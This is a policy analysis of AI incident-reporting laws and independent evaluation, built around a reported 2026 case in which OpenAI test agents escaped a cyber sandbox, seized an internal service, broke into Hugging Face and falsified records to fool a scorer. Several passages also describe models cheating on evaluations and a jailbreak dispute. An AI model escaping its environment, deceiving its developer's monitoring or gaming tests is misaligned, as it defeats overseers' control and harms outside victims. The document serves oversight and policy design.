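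In all three states, a developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

The Illinois start date comes from BillTrack50, a legislation tracker. A summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), could be read to mean that the reporting duty begins only in 2028. In the law, that date applies to published safety frameworks and outside audits, and the reporting section has no start date of its own.

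The state laws recognise four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

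A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

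These definitions are narrow, and the reporting duty they trigger is very small. If thieves copied the weights of a leading model, the developer would not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt. The report could be four sentences long, and the list of required contents does not explicitly include the name of the model or the victim. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report. New York can fine one up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer counts as large if its revenue exceeds $500 million a year, so a first fine would be less than 0.2% of its annual revenue.

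### When would the reports have been due?

On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. The table shows when each deadline would have expired if the attack had been reportable everywhere. It also includes two earlier dates when OpenAI staff noticed something was wrong.

| Start of the clock | 72 hours (New York, Illinois) | 5 days (EU Code) | 15 days (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
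| A team notices forbidden internet access, around 26 May | 29 May | 31 May | 10 June |
| OpenAI discovers that agents took over its package service, 5 July | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| OpenAI makes the link to Hugging Face, 20 July | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

OpenAI told the public about the attack on 21 July, sooner than any of these laws would have required it to file a report. A duty to report the escape could have made more difference. If the clock had started on 5 July, a 72-hour deadline would have expired about three days before the first data left Hugging Face, while California's would have expired a week after the attack ended. Even a report within 72 hours might have changed little, because it would have described a break-in at OpenAI with no known victim, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. But it would have given somebody outside the company a reason to ask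 about the restart.

The May date also raises the question of whose knowledge starts the reporting period, which none of the state reporting clauses specifies. One team at OpenAI knew about the agents' message board long before the leaders responsible for incidents did. If the period starts only when senior staff find out, a company with poor internal communication gets more time to report.

New York's law also covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, which could exclude an internal research model run elsewhere. The EU Act probably doesn't cover that model either, but some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which might have been enough to create a duty to report. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Zaheed Kara's GovAI policy brief of 18 September 2026, mentions that OpenAI notified the EU authorities but gives no date, so it doesn't show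 whether OpenAI met the Code's five-day limit.

### Was the July attack a critical safety incident?

Nobody has reported deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses from the attack, so only the category about deception could apply. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis from the Institute for Law and AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) find uncertainty in each element of that category.

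The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen information. This could have been deception, or they could have been using every available means to finish their task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The METR and Redwood investigators later found that some agents had falsified parts of their own records to fool the automated scorer.

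The falsified records strengthen the case for deception, but OpenAI apparently wasn't running the scorer. A regulator would have to decide whether trying to fool an imaginary check counts as trying to subvert the developer's monitoring. I'm inclined to say yes, because the agents thought the check was real, but a lawyer for the developer could reasonably disagree.

California's law has an exception for some safety evaluations, but it probably did not apply to OpenAI's test. The exception covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", which here means deceiving the developer. OpenAI designed its test to bring out hacking skills on set tasks and, as Arnold and Llerena point out, does not seem to have planned for an attack on a real company. The public broadcaster KQED described the exception more broadly, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation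 OpenAI was running.

Arnold and Llerena consider **increased catastrophic risk** the hardest element to satisfy, because the attack injured nobody, did limited financial damage and fell far short of the scale of disaster the laws describe. The element could still arguably be met, because the laws require evidence of increased risk rather than harm, and the agents did two of the three things on the statutory list by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading their developer's control. But somebody would have to show that the same behaviour could plausibly kill dozens of people or destroy $1 billion of property.

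Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office added that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Mission Local doesn't quote either of them on which required element was missing. The hearing took place 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published most of the evidence about deception, so the state judged the attack without some of the most relevant facts.

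California's SB 53 requires an annual review, starting by 1 January 2027, of its definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The review can lead to recommendations about which companies the law covers, but it need not consider which incidents they must report. Changing the list of reportable incidents would take a new law. Governor Gavin Newsom's office was therefore only partly right when it defended SB 53 as designed to be updated as threats change. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his stricter 2024 bill, which Newsom vetoed, would have covered the attack. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill but have since called for SB 53 to be strengthened.

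### Reporting before confirmation

Under the deception category, a developer has to report an incident only if the incident demonstrates increased catastrophic risk. To show this, the developer must establish what the model did, whether it would do so again and how much damage it could cause. These are the tasks of confirmation and capability assessment, which a report should help to start. Arnold and Llerena object that reporting exists to produce this information, so the law should not require it in advance.

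OpenAI took 25 days to settle GPT-6 Astra's cyber level. If a developer took as long to decide that an incident showed increased risk, California's 15 days might begin only then, and the state might not hear about the incident for 40 days. New York and Illinois reduce this problem by starting the clock when the developer reasonably believes that every element is present, but a developer that avoids looking closely may never form that belief.

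A short first notice would avoid most of this if the duty to send it depended on facts that staff can observe. For example, a law could require notice within 72 hours whenever a model gets past the limits of its environment and gains access to a system it was not authorised to use. On 5 July, OpenAI could have reported that agents had taken control of an internal service, that it had taken the service offline, and that it did not yet know whether the agents had reached anyone else's systems. It would not have needed to decide whether the agents' behaviour was deceptive or potentially catastrophic.

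The fuller report could follow once the developer has contained the incident. Arnold and Llerena suggest it should cover, among other things, how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions and incentives the model had, and how its safeguards differed from those of public models. They also want it to cover how long detection took, whether there had been earlier warnings, when the developer told the victims and how the developer plans to restart testing. Officials could use this information to judge whether the event showed a new capability, a worrying propensity or a badly built test environment.

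Arnold and Llerena think reporting deadlines could be relaxed for many incidents, including the one at Hugging Face. That seems right for the full explanation but not for the first notice, because other victims may need to replace exposed credentials.

Reporting in two stages has drawbacks. Some first notices will turn out to describe harmless configuration errors, and officials may overreact to one or stop reading the notices. The developer has to write two documents, and its lawyers may make the first so cautious that it is nearly useless. The developer may never send the second unless that has a deadline too. The state laws let a developer amend its report when it learns more, but do not require it to. The EU Code, by contrast, calls for updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

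### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI argues that the public learned about this year's incidents from developers, victims, government testers and independent researchers, even though several places already had reporting laws. It recommends that governments:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
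4. require more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions;
5. specify what data developers must preserve;
6. pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports;
7. require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and make sure that lessons reach the rest of the industry.

Near misses are the most important addition, because developers would have to report incidents even if nobody had been hurt. The recommendation on internal use would matter more in Europe than in the three states, whose laws already cover unreleased models and require developers to disclose whether an incident involved internal use. The officials read California's law as excluding the July attack because it did not meet the threshold.

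Requiring developers to preserve data from incidents would improve the state laws at little cost. The laws make developers keep, for five years, unredacted versions of the documents they publish, but do not mention the transcripts and logs of an incident. If the 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI gave its outside investigators averaged three million tokens, they would take up roughly 16 gigabytes as plain text, which fits on a phone. Storing the exact model, the test environment and any customers' private data would be harder, so the laws would have to specify what to keep and for how long.

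Attribution is harder. Developers could register the network addresses their test agents use, which would let a victim look up a suspicious visitor's address. But an escaped agent may relay its traffic through other people's machines, as the July agents did, so registration would help much more with accidental trespass than with a determined intruder.

Developers already have a voluntary channel for sharing lessons. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. The institute found it unclear how they use the agreement. That makes it hard to know whether developers warned one another before the summer, when several of them had agents escape from cyber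 tests.

### Too many reports, and other objections

The Frontier Model Forum worries that compulsory reporting of near misses would overwhelm officials with trivial reports. Whether it would depends mostly on the reporting threshold. If every alarm from the hypothetical monitoring tool described earlier led to a report, one developer would file about 40,000 a year. If developers reported only confirmed unauthorised escapes, and five developers each confirmed two a week, officials would receive 520 reports a year, which is within the range that O'Brien and colleagues thought a small office could handle. Arnold and Llerena sensibly propose that the lighter a reporting duty is, the wider the range of incidents it can cover. Governments can reserve demands that take a developer weeks to meet for a narrow range of incidents.

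Voluntary reporting could cover some of the remaining cases. Wei and Heim examined nine incident-reporting systems in safety-critical industries and discussed how mandatory thresholds and voluntary reporting can work together. A developer might, for example, have to report an agent that entered another company's system but could choose whether to report one that tried a forbidden command and failed.

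Reporting could also distract staff from containment. This is a good reason not to demand a root-cause analysis within three days, but a four-sentence notice should take about an hour. OpenAI wrote a public announcement within a day of linking its agents to the attack. The law should still let a developer have someone who is not running the response send the notice.

Developers have more reason to fear leaks, because a useful second report would contain details of safeguards and perhaps of unknown software flaws. All three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests, and California and Illinois tell officials to "strongly consider" trade secrets and security before passing the reports on. Officials could also leave the most sensitive technical evidence on the developer's premises and record only their conclusions.

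But secrecy leaves the public with very little information. The states will publish only annual summaries of anonymised, combined information, starting in 2027 in California, in 2028 in New York and by 2029 in Illinois. There are so few frontier developers that a summary of the July attack detailed enough to be useful would identify OpenAI. Officials will therefore be tempted to leave out the incidents that the public most needs to understand.

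### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from some of the legal consequences of an incident if the company reports it promptly and honestly. Developers have reason to want one because, under existing laws, a frank account of a mistake could become evidence against the company that wrote it. New York's reporting office must consider sending reports to the state's attorney general, who can sue for penalties. Developers in Illinois send their reports directly to that state's attorney general.

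*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme and penalising negligent or deliberate misreporting. Without the penalties, the liability protection would reward a company for filing a misleading report before anyone else found out.

The protection should cover the report, but not everything it describes. In the July incident, the state might have agreed not to use an early notice about the package service as evidence in a penalty case, while leaving Hugging Face free to seek compensation for the break-in. Otherwise a developer could escape responsibility for harming someone else by reporting it first. California already protects honest mistakes to some extent. Its ban on false statements about catastrophic risk exempts a developer's good-faith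 statements that were reasonable at the time.

Supporters often point to aviation. According to *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a commentary from the Canary Institute, aviation staff who promptly and voluntarily report a near miss almost always avoid discipline. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a pilot who reports an error mainly fears for their own job, while an AI company may also fear losing customers or having to delay a product, and no regulator can promise to prevent either. GovAI's proposal for a trial makes sense because nobody yet knows how much more developers would report.

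Protecting employees who report problems could be at least as important. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff who report serious dangers or violations to the authorities, but this protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found the agents' message board might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

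### The federal level

The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in September 2026, as Mission Local noted. The main proposal for incident reporting is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July with four co-sponsors from both parties. It would require a report to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, while an earlier draft allowed 15 days.

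*Congress moves at tech pace* describes four triggers for reporting, three of which require no harm: unauthorised access to model weights, deception of the developer, and loss of control. The commentary's author, who is not a lawyer, thinks any escape from a sandbox would count as loss of control. On that reading, OpenAI would have had to report the July escape even if its agents had never touched Hugging Face. But the author also wants Congress to define "loss of control" to secure this reading, which suggests a developer could dispute it.

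The bill has weaknesses too. Its list of what a report must contain is almost as short as the states', and it gives officials no power to demand documents or question staff. A new under secretary would run the system, but the bill provides no money. The Commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but for most developers, officials would not have to pass incident reports to the secretary. The bill would also replace the states' rules on incident reporting. According to the commentary, if a court struck down the federal duties, the ban on state rules might survive, which would leave no federal or state duty to report.

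The people running a federal system would also have to interpret the number of reports carefully. Fewer reported escapes could mean that models had become safer, that they had learned to escape only when unmonitored, or that developers had stopped looking for escapes.

### What a state agency can do with a report

California's Office of Emergency Services must review every report developers send it, but SB 53 gives it no power to obtain the transcripts, question the developer's staff or test the model. The office could not tell from a short description of an agent's escape from a test whether the model had found a difficult new flaw or used access that had been left unsecured. Arnold and Llerena doubt that states have the resources, expertise or political legitimacy to handle serious national-security risks alone.

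The office can still keep a dated record of what the developer claimed, which later investigators can compare with the evidence. It can also look for patterns across companies. An agency that received early reports of the summer's break-ins from both OpenAI and Anthropic could have suspected a common problem with test environments, even if it understood neither incident in detail.

All three states let members of the public report critical safety incidents, so a victim such as Hugging Face could file a report before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. But officials must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's. This priority is strange, given that the victim in July recognised the attack first.

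When a report requires technical judgement, the agency's best option is to pass it to somebody who can test the model, such as CAISI. California and Illinois expressly allow officials to send incident reports to the federal government, but their sharing clauses do not mention the summaries that large developers must regularly submit about the risks of using models internally. New York allows its office to share both. It can also charge large developers for the cost of running the office and write new rules about the information they must provide after an incident, so it could hire technical staff and ask for better reports. California's agency is limited to what SB 53 provides.

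None of the three laws sets a deadline for forwarding a report or explicitly provides for warning companies that may be the next victims. A developer in New York could meet its 72-hour deadline, and the report could then wait weeks before anyone who could assess it saw it. Sharing reports with allies would need further agreements. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act lets European authorities exchange confidential information with countries that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements, which could give American officials access to the fuller reports that developers file in Europe.

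## Are several evaluators more reliable than one?

Two evaluators are less likely than one to miss a dangerous capability, but the second adds little if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Adding an evaluator also leads to more false alarms and means more people know the dangerous details.

### The case for several

In most industries, a manufacturer can't simply declare its own product safe. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) cites cars, toys and medicines as examples, and objects that AI developers still test their own models or choose who does. An evaluator that wants to work with a developer again has a reason to be lenient, as Wijk and colleagues acknowledged. A second evaluator can correct for this if it doesn't depend on that developer's goodwill.

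Having several evaluators also makes it harder for one government to suppress a finding. Transformer attributes the White House's removal of CAISI's director in April partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. In June the administration reportedly stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, but UK AISI continued to publish its own. The Federation of American Scientists expects recent Supreme Court decisions to make US agencies less independent, so the risk of suppression may outlast the current administration.

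Different bodies also have different expertise. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that information about hacking may best go to a cybersecurity agency and information about biology to a biosecurity agency, instead of all of it going to one office.

Finally, incidents can happen faster than one body can investigate them. On 28 July, UK AISI discovered that agents in its own tests had acted against outsiders. METR's investigators started work at OpenAI on 29 July, and Anthropic disclosed its three breaches on 30 July. If UK AISI had been the only outside evaluator, it would have faced two developers' incidents while dealing with its own, and nobody could have checked its account of its own incident. Even with more than one evaluator, capacity may have been short, since METR announced its investigation of Anthropic almost six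 weeks after the disclosure.

### The case for one

Experts are scarce, and dividing them among several bodies could leave each with too few. UK AISI needed five months to build its hardest cyber range, and a second institute that built a similar one would spend as long on work that might add little.

Secrecy is another reason to use fewer evaluators. Kolt and colleagues warn that outsiders could intercept information about dangerous capabilities and that the intended recipients could misuse it. They suggest that developers might share the most sensitive findings with only some government bodies.

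*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators have minimal information about the model and can only send it inputs and read its outputs. At the highest, they have comprehensive information and can study the model's internal workings. The highest level should produce better evidence, but if three institutes each held a copy of the weights, thieves would have three more places to steal them from. Evaluators can avoid this by working on the developer's premises, though they then rely on the developer's equipment.

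Each test site is also another place where an accident can start, as UK AISI's own incident in July showed. If each evaluator had a 5% chance of an accident per year (an invented figure), six of them would have a 26% chance of at least one. The increase would be smaller if the six split the tests that one evaluator would otherwise run.

A single evaluator can also give one clear answer, whereas a minister who receives two conflicting reports may wait for a third. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly objected that the British and American institutes don't use standardised tests. The complaint is fair, although developers also benefit from having fewer tests to satisfy. The international network of institutes completed its first guidance on best practice in July, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice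 and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Common guidance should make results easier to compare, but if it leads every institute to use the same tests, they will all miss the same problems. It would be safer to standardise how evaluators report their results, including the number of runs and the version tested, and let them choose different tests.

### How much does a second evaluator add?

If two evaluators each miss a real capability 30% of the time and their errors are independent, both miss it 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so adding the second evaluator reduces misses by 70%.

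Engineers who install backup equipment face the same problem. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen define common-cause failures as multiple failures with a shared cause, and warn that they can defeat the purpose of a backup. exida's *The Importance of Considering Common Cause with Redundant Systems* gives the example of two controllers that share a circuit board in the same housing. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* calculates a 0.16% chance that a system with two redundant disks fails within a year. Ignoring the common cause would give 0.03%.

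The same method works for evaluators. Let *p* be the chance that each one misses the capability, and *b* the share of its misses that come from a cause that affects both. The shared cause makes both miss with probability *bp*. Each also misses for its own reasons with probability (1 − *b*)*p*, and both do so with probability ((1 − *b*)*p*)². The total chance that both miss is:

*bp* + ((1 − *b*)*p*)²

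With *p* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.5, this is 0.15 + 0.0225, or about 17%. This is slightly off because the formula only roughly accounts for cases where both kinds of failure happen at once. The exact figure is 17.6%.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both of two evaluators miss | All of three evaluators miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 3% |
| A quarter | 13% | 9% |
| Half | 17% | 15% |
| Three quarters | 23% | 23% |
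| All | 30% | 30% |

If half the misses have a common cause, adding evaluators cannot bring the chance that all of them miss a problem below 15%. For two evaluators that share only a quarter of their misses, that chance is 13%. Making evaluators more different can therefore reduce misses more than adding another one.

The calculation also partly supports concentration. If pooling all the experts in one body halved its miss rate to 15%, that body would slightly outperform two separate evaluators that share half their misses. It would need a miss rate below 9% to beat two fully independent evaluators.

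Nobody seems to have measured *b* for AI evaluators, but it is probably well above zero. OpenAI's first selection of 285 transcripts contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. A second team given the same selection would have had the same gap, however skilled and honest it was. Charnock and colleagues say that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time, and any of these could make two teams miss the same thing. The model can also cause errors in more than one evaluation. Cheating by models affected both UK AISI's cyber tests and METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

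### Combining the verdicts

The 9% figure assumes that people act if either evaluator raises an alarm. This rule catches more real capabilities but produces more false alarms. If each evaluator wrongly flags 5% of harmless models, independently of the other, at least one of them will flag 9.75% of harmless models (1 − 0.95²). Acting only when both raise an alarm almost eliminates false alarms but misses about half of the real capabilities.

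| Rule | Misses, independent errors | False alarms, independent errors | Misses, half of errors shared | False alarms, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on one evaluator | 30% | 5% | 30% | 5% |
| Act if either raises an alarm | 9% | 10% | 17% | 7% |
| Act only if both do | 51% | 0.3% | 43% | 3% |

The choice of rule should depend on what happens next. Suppose that before the tests, there is a 10% chance that the model has the capability. The evaluators' results change that chance as follows:

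| Result | Chance the capability is real, independent errors | Chance the capability is real, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both raise an alarm | 96% | 71% |
| One does and the other doesn't | 33% | 37% |
| Neither does | 1% | 2% |

When the two evaluators disagree, there is roughly a one in three chance that the capability is real. By the earlier rule for pauses, that justifies any measure that would cause less than about a third of the loss it would prevent if the capability is real, such as delaying a release for a week or limiting access to vetted users. It would not justify withdrawing a widely used product for months if that would cause half as much loss as the danger. Before withdrawing such a product, officials should normally want both evaluators to agree, or one to reproduce the other's finding.

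Lifting a restriction, by contrast, should normally require both evaluators to test the model and find no dangerous capabilities. A missing result shouldn't count as a pass. For example, UK AISI could not test Mythos 5.1, so its lack of findings was no evidence that the model was safe.

Agreement is much less convincing when evaluators share their errors, because there is then a 29% chance that the capability isn't real even if both raise an alarm. The starting probability also matters. If it were 1% instead of 10%, a split verdict between independent evaluators would raise it only to about 4%.

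Both rules can fail in ways the table doesn't show. If an alarm from either evaluator is enough to stop a release, one careless evaluator can hold up every release. If officials need alarms from both, an evaluator too close to the developer can protect it by not raising one. Each evaluator may also work less carefully if it assumes the other will catch its mistakes.

Officials also shouldn't treat the results as votes, because one genuine success proves that a model can do something, however many other evaluators fail. When evaluators disagree, the most useful next step is for the one that found nothing to repeat the successful run with the same model version, tools and prompts. If it succeeds, the dispute about capability is over. If it doesn't, the two can compare set-ups to find out whether the first result came from cheating, leaked answers or a mistake.

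### When testers have disagreed

Government institutes have rarely contradicted each other in public, partly because few of them test the same models. Most documented disagreements are between a developer and an outside body.

#### DeepSeek V4 Pro

According to data from its Chinese developer, DeepSeek, the V4 Pro model was about as capable as American models released roughly two months earlier. CAISI (2026) tested it in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind.

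CAISI first ruled out a simple explanation. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of scientific knowledge, so it was unlikely to have set the model up wrongly. The difference came mostly from the choice of tests, as CAISI's own results show:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, scientific knowledge | 91% | 90% |
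| PUMaC 2024, mathematics | 95% | 96% |
| PortBench, software engineering, not public | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract reasoning, not public | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking | 46% | 32%, partly estimated |

CAISI's combined score across nine tests implied that Opus 4.6 had about three times the odds of DeepSeek's model of solving a given task, although the two models look equal in the first two rows. DeepSeek may have trained on material similar to the public tests, or reported the tests on which its model did best. But the hacking tasks came from a public platform and DeepSeek's model still did badly on them, so exposure to public tests can't be the whole explanation.

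CAISI is a US agency assessing a Chinese competitor, so it may have its own bias. It reduced this risk by committing to its tests before seeing the results. The two sides never agreed on a figure, but readers can see why the figures differ.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave a third estimate, putting DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind. That estimate covers only hacking, while CAISI's eight months covers five subjects. The institutes broadly agree on GLM-5.2's hacking ability. CAISI found it similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was released in February. GLM-5.2 was available by mid-July, when Hugging Face used it, so it was at most about five months behind on that measure.

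#### Fable 5

The June dispute over Fable 5 was about how much one jailbreak mattered. The government treated Amazon's finding as dangerous. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Anthropic objected that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to every developer.

Anthropic later retested the examples in Amazon's report. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight models it tried could write the one working demonstration of an attack. This is fairly strong evidence that the jailbreak gave attackers little they didn't already have, although Anthropic had a strong interest in that result. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both very strong. Its finding doesn't show how much the jailbreak helped attackers, because a safeguard can be strong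 overall and still let through something dangerous.

Anthropic says the new classifier that ended the dispute blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless coding requests, so the alarm continued to cause some problems after the dispute ended.

Anthropic has since started drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores four things: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure. With a shared scale in June, both sides would have known which comparison to run, though that wouldn't have settled the argument. The scale would be more credible if outside evaluators helped write it, since the named partners all develop AI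 models.

#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI and UK AISI got opposite results on whether GPT-6 Astra attacks systems outside its task, and the model looked more capable on UK AISI's hardest cyber range than on Irregular's hardest challenges. If the evaluators exchanged tasks and ran them on the same version of the model, they could see how much of the difference came from the tests. Until then, decisions about safeguards should give more weight to UK AISI's finding of unsanctioned attacks than to OpenAI's clean result, because the model's repeated failures still matter even if it behaved well in another situation.

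Joint testing avoids open disagreement but can hide useful differences between evaluators. UK AISI and CAISI jointly evaluated the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found it well behind leading American models at offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institutes could pool their staff, but readers got one assessment instead of two to compare. Institutes that test jointly could keep most of the benefit of separate assessments by recording their own conclusions before discussing them.

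### Which kinds of independence matter

Independent access probably matters most, because nobody can find a capability in a version they can't test or an action in a transcript they never see. If a developer chooses the same data for everyone, evaluators with different funders and skills will still miss the same things. A second investigator who draws a fresh random sample, as Wijk and colleagues did at OpenAI, is much more useful than one who rereads the first investigator's selection.

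The DeepSeek case shows that independent methods matter almost as much. CAISI, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has worked with Scale AI on a set of 600 chemistry questions. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, a Scale executive argues that governments need tests that models have never seen, because models learn to do well on widely available ones. Scale has an interest in making this argument because it builds such tests, but CAISI's results on private tests support it. If every institute adopted Scale's questions, though, any flaw in them would affect every institute's results.

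Financial independence affects what evaluators are willing to report more than what they can find. It matters most for unwelcome findings and for judgements that are hard to check, such as whether a developer cooperated well. An evaluator paid by the developer can still produce a trustworthy count of successful attacks if someone else can repeat the runs.

An evaluator in a second jurisdiction protects against a government that wants to suppress a result, but its access to the model isn't guaranteed. In September, a White House request was reportedly enough to interrupt British testing of American models. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes the return of access in October as a reversal of US policy that British ministers had to negotiate. For closed American models, the British and American institutes are less independent than they look,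 because one government can affect what both of them test or publish. They are much more independent when they test open-weight models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which each can download without permission.

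## How could independent confirmation be arranged before an incident?

OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and agreed terms with outside investigators on 29 July. The investigators needed a third visit to get a nearly complete set of transcripts. A standing agreement could have saved much of that time, because the two sides can decide in advance who may read the records and who controls publication, without knowing what the incident will be.

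The main designs differ in who does the work and whether the developer can refuse.

| Design | On the day of an incident | Who pays | Powers | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public investigation board | Orders the developer to keep the evidence, then decides whether to open a case | Taxpayers | Subpoenas in one US proposal, but no fines | Evidence that survives until investigators arrive |
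| Embedded evaluators | Start reading the records at once, from inside the company | The developer, or the evaluator's own donors | Whatever the contract allows | The developer's continued consent |
| Auditors | Usually nothing until the next audit | The developer | Can report that the developer broke its own rules | Clear standards to audit against |
| Evaluation clearinghouse | Picks an accredited auditor and sends it in | Developers, through a shared fee | Accredits and oversees auditors | Developers choosing to join |
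| National-security incident regime | Receives a report within 24 hours and coordinates containment | Presumably taxpayers | Can demand records and access, and order changes | An agency with skilled testers |

A country could adopt several of these, since they are useful at different stages.

### A public investigation board

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents and the Chemical Safety Board investigates chemical releases. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) describes how NTSB investigators travel to the site, read flight and maintenance records and interview staff. The board cannot write safety rules, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides what airlines must change.

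Senator Ed Markey proposed something similar for AI in September 2026. His Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations would have five members, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. It could issue subpoenas and would have to publish its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. Such a board could have asked why OpenAI's staff let the hacking test continue on 27 June, which the outside investigators had agreed not to examine. But it might not have taken the case, because the bill focuses on federal systems and critical infrastructure, and Hugging Face is not clearly either.

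A rival House bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would put a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that members would need a majority vote to open an investigation and their reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability. The article mentions rules on access to information but no subpoena power. Without that power, the board would depend on the developer to cooperate voluntarily, much as METR did.

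The United States has tried a review board for cyber incidents. DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have put the existing board into law, with outside experts serving two-year terms in a personal capacity. Congress did not pass it, and the department dismissed the board's members in January 2025. The Washington Times (2024) reported that conflicts of interest were also a difficulty, because cybersecurity specialists move between government and the companies a board might investigate. AI has even fewer specialists, so a board would probably have to borrow some from developers and keep them off cases involving their employers.

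Boards are also slow. That matters little after a plane crash, because the wreck stays put, but a developer can change, restrict or delete a model within minutes. But only the order to preserve evidence has to be fast, and the board's chair could issue it before the members vote. A preserved model is in one respect better evidence than a wreck, because investigators can put copies of it through the same events hundreds of times.

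### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The first evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for this work directly and already had a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter, arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

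Anthropic's agreement with METR looks much more independent. Since 15 October, six METR employees have had company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors (CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). They cannot see customer data, legally privileged exchanges or, in most cases, the model's architecture. Anthropic can require redactions in these narrow categories but cannot veto a report, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions are excessive (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*).

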